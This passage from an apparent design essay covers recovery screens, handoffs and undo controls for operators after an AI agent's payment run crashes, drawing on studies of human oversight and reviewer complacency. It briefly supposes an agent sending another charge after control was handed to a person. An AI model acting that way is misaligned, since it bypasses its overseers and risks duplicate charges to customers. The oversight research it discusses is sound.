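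### The invoice task on one screen

Suppose now that the charge did carry an idempotency key, K1, which the payment service honours for 24 hours, but that the service publishes no limit on delays. At 12:06 the operator's screen might open with this message: "The harness crashed at 12:00:40. One charge of 1,200 euros is unresolved. Do not create a new charge." Below it would be the four steps:

| Step | Status | Latest evidence | Late effect possible? | Permitted next step | Deadline |
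|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert invoice 204 | Committed | PostgreSQL returned "committed" and the row is there, 12:04 | No | None needed | None |
| Charge 1,200 euros | Outcome unknown | Intent record, 12:00:00; no charge in the service's list, 12:05:00 | Yes, with no known limit | Resend the stored request with K1 | K1 expires at 12:00 tomorrow |
| Add the ledger line | Not sent | No intent record; file unchanged, 12:05:30 | No | Add the line, which records only the issued invoice | End of today |
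| Email the customer | Not sent | No intent record in a log forced to disk, 12:04 | No | Hold until the charge is settled | End of today; can't be recalled once sent |

The operator can finish the ledger immediately. The message above the table gives the most important instruction, and operators don't need to understand idempotency keys to follow it.

Once the operator resends the charge and the service confirms it, the second row changes to "committed" and the email becomes a permitted step. If the company later refunds the customer, the row changes to "compensated" and links to both the charge and the refund.

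The interface should show a separate warning for K1's deadline. After the deadline passes, the permitted step should change from "resend" to "find out what happened to the first request". The old button should be removed because resending is no longer safe and could cause a second charge.

### What a handoff must contain

Sometimes the operator can't settle an action and has to pass it to somebody who can. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff include the requests involved, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the permitted next actions and the resources already used. The recipient also needs to know who is now responsible and whether anything is still running. For the missing charge, the handoff could read:

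- Request: one charge of 1,200 euros to customer 77 for invoice 204, with key K1. The exact stored request is attached.
- Known effects: invoice 204 exists. Nobody has sent the email.
- Still possible: the service never received the charge, has delayed it, or has made it without listing it yet.
- Evidence: no charge in the live account's list at 12:05:00. The harness stopped at 12:00:40.
- Remaining work: settle the charge, then email the customer today.
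- Permitted: resend the attached request with K1 before 12:00 tomorrow. Do not create a new charge or a new key.
- Already tried: two searches of the service's list. Nobody has repeated the charge.
- Control: automatic restarts are off. Dana in the finance team is responsible from 12:10, and no one else should act on the charge.

The last item prevents a mistake that no label can catch, in which the sender and the recipient both try to resolve the charge.

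The handoff continues after this message is sent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes separately measuring how long the recipient takes to acknowledge the message and how long they take to gain competent control. Dana might reply at 12:12 but need until 12:40 to get access to the payment account. The paper also proposes counting the actions the agent takes during the delay. If the agent sends another charge at 12:30, the handoff message is out of date, however well it was written.

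### What user studies have tested

No user study of agent oversight from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can work out what happened after an interruption. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent work and could approve or veto its actions. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), participants compared videos of agents repairing damage and judged which had done better. Neither task required participants to decide whether a lost request had taken effect.

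The closest study tested TaskVM. Each of the 37 participants supervised tasks both with TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. During the tasks, an application's layout might change or a simulated colleague might alter a record, and the participant then had to correct the agent. The runs were recordings, so both interfaces showed the agent behaving the same way.

Participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with chat (5.56 versus 4.63 out of 7) and trusted it more. But their corrections succeeded equally often with both interfaces, in 12 of 35 scored attempts at the moment they intervened and 18 of 35 by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat these equal rates as a check that the recordings favoured neither interface. The study gives no evidence that participants' greater confidence came with more successful corrections.

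Some participants also answered questions about which changes had taken effect, which is close to what an operator needs to work out after a crash. They got 85 per cent right with TaskVM and 73 per cent with chat, but only eight people answered under both conditions, too few to establish a difference.

To test the status table directly, researchers could give people records of interrupted runs whose true outcomes the researchers know, then count duplicate charges and abandoned payments and measure speed and trust. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for the table rests on the failures it is meant to prevent and on indirect evidence about how people read such screens.

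### Too much to read

Six columns may be too many for someone responsible for dozens of runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people considered a full record of an agent's steps long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. On a task about the price of aquarium tickets, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

Shorter displays created other problems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

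That favours organising a recovery screen by results, with the unresolved ones first. The screen can collapse finished steps as long as the operator can open the evidence for each. It should also list what a search failed to find, since several participants wanted this and one complained that the other summaries conveyed more confidence than the evidence supported.

Asking for too many decisions can be as harmful as showing too much text. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred and starts approving them without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the problem partly to user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had set actions to be allowed automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but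 not its effect on the files.

A recovery screen should therefore ask for a decision only when a person's judgement could change what happens. If written rules allow only one safe step, such as rereading the list at 12:04:10, the harness can take it and update the row.

### Trusting a tidy screen

A clear table may also lead people to stop checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used their findings to design a new interface and tested it with another 12 people, who found errors faster than before. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

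In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap. They had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In 71 tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and people failed to fix it in 43 of them. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check pointed to the defect, they readily noticed it.

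The label "outcome unknown" could work like that failed check, by turning a missing reply into a visible problem. This is an inference from programming tasks, and the benefit may not last. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but an operator may well become less careful after a run of rows that turn out to be fine.

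The opposite risk is that the interface labels an action "committed" when it was not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants in an experiment with 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The interface should therefore let people check a label by opening the service's own record with one click.

A company can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes giving them materially wrong proposals while blocking the proposed actions, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. An occasional false label on a recovery screen could test them in the same way, as long as the system reveals the test before anyone relies on the label.

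### What an undo button promises

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common design advice to put an undo button beside each reversible action and say clearly when undoing is impossible. This is a good start, but whether an action is reversible can change after the agent takes it.

According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the coding agent OpenDev has an undo command that reverses the creation of a file by deleting it. If a colleague has since added a page of notes to that file, the command would delete the notes too. It relies mainly on a list held in memory, which a crash can erase, and the list covers only file changes made through the agent's own tools. OpenDev also saves copies of the project's files at each step that changes them, but neither method can recall an email.

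*Can You Undo It?* (2026) concludes that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act without supervision. A sound claim that somebody can restore the earlier state requires the data from before the change, the authority to restore it, a tested way to do so and protection for later work. The claim must also exclude outside effects that nobody can reverse. The interface could check these conditions when the operator opens it and remove the undo button if any of them no longer holds.

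An undo button's label should describe what the button will do. "Refund 1,200 euros" is more accurate than "Undo payment", and a preview can show that the customer will see two entries and that the email will remain in their inbox. TaskVM's preview marks the effects it can't reverse automatically. It treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification, but that overstates the remedy in the billing task, where the customer may already have acted on the first email. "Correction sent" would be a better status.

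People will probably use whatever undo control they get. In the TaskVM study, 11 of the 37 participants used its rollback a total of 17 times, and 13 of those uses were in tasks that didn't call for it. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only 4 of 6 attempts, so after an undo the interface should keep the old label until there is evidence that the earlier state was restored.

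### Operators who can't act on the remote system

An accurate list of next steps is frustrating if the operator can't take any of them. The operator may not have access to the payment account, or may not know how the agent works. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to integrate the agent, and thought that team had probably chosen the model.

The interface should show steps that the person viewing it can take. An operator without payment credentials should see "Ask Dana to resend with K1" and a prepared handoff instead of a disabled button. If only the payment company can cancel the request, the screen should give the company's support address and the reference to quote.

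The interface should still show the forbidden steps. The operator may have other ways to reach the service, such as its website, and could create a new charge there without knowing that the first is unresolved. Everyone who can see the run should also see the warning against a new charge.

### One user and an operations team

Someone who uses an agent for their own invoices usually knows what they wanted and owns the accounts, but may never have heard of a late commit. They need one sentence about the unresolved charge, one recommended action and a way to see the evidence. They may also have been away when the run stopped, since most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent working and come back later. The screen therefore has to make sense to someone who saw none of the run.

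This user often has nobody to refer the problem to except the payment company. The interface should draft a message to the company for them and remind them before K1 expires. If they close the window, it should keep the charge marked as unresolved, since they may not have decided what to do.

An operations team may have access to every system but know little about what each user intended, and one outage can leave it with forty charges whose outcome is unknown. Forty separate alerts would make the few urgent ones hard to find. The screen should group charges affected by the same outage, then sort them by deadline and amount. Once the payment company confirms what it did with the waiting requests, the team can check that the confirmation covers every charge in the group, then update them all together.

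Teams also need a way to claim each unresolved action, so that two people don't repair it at the same time, and a record of it that carries over between shifts. Colleagues may judge the same risk differently. When reviewers for *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions by risk, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Written limits can settle routine cases. For example, a team might let any operator resend a charge under its original key, but require a finance manager to approve a new charge while the outcome of the first is unknown.
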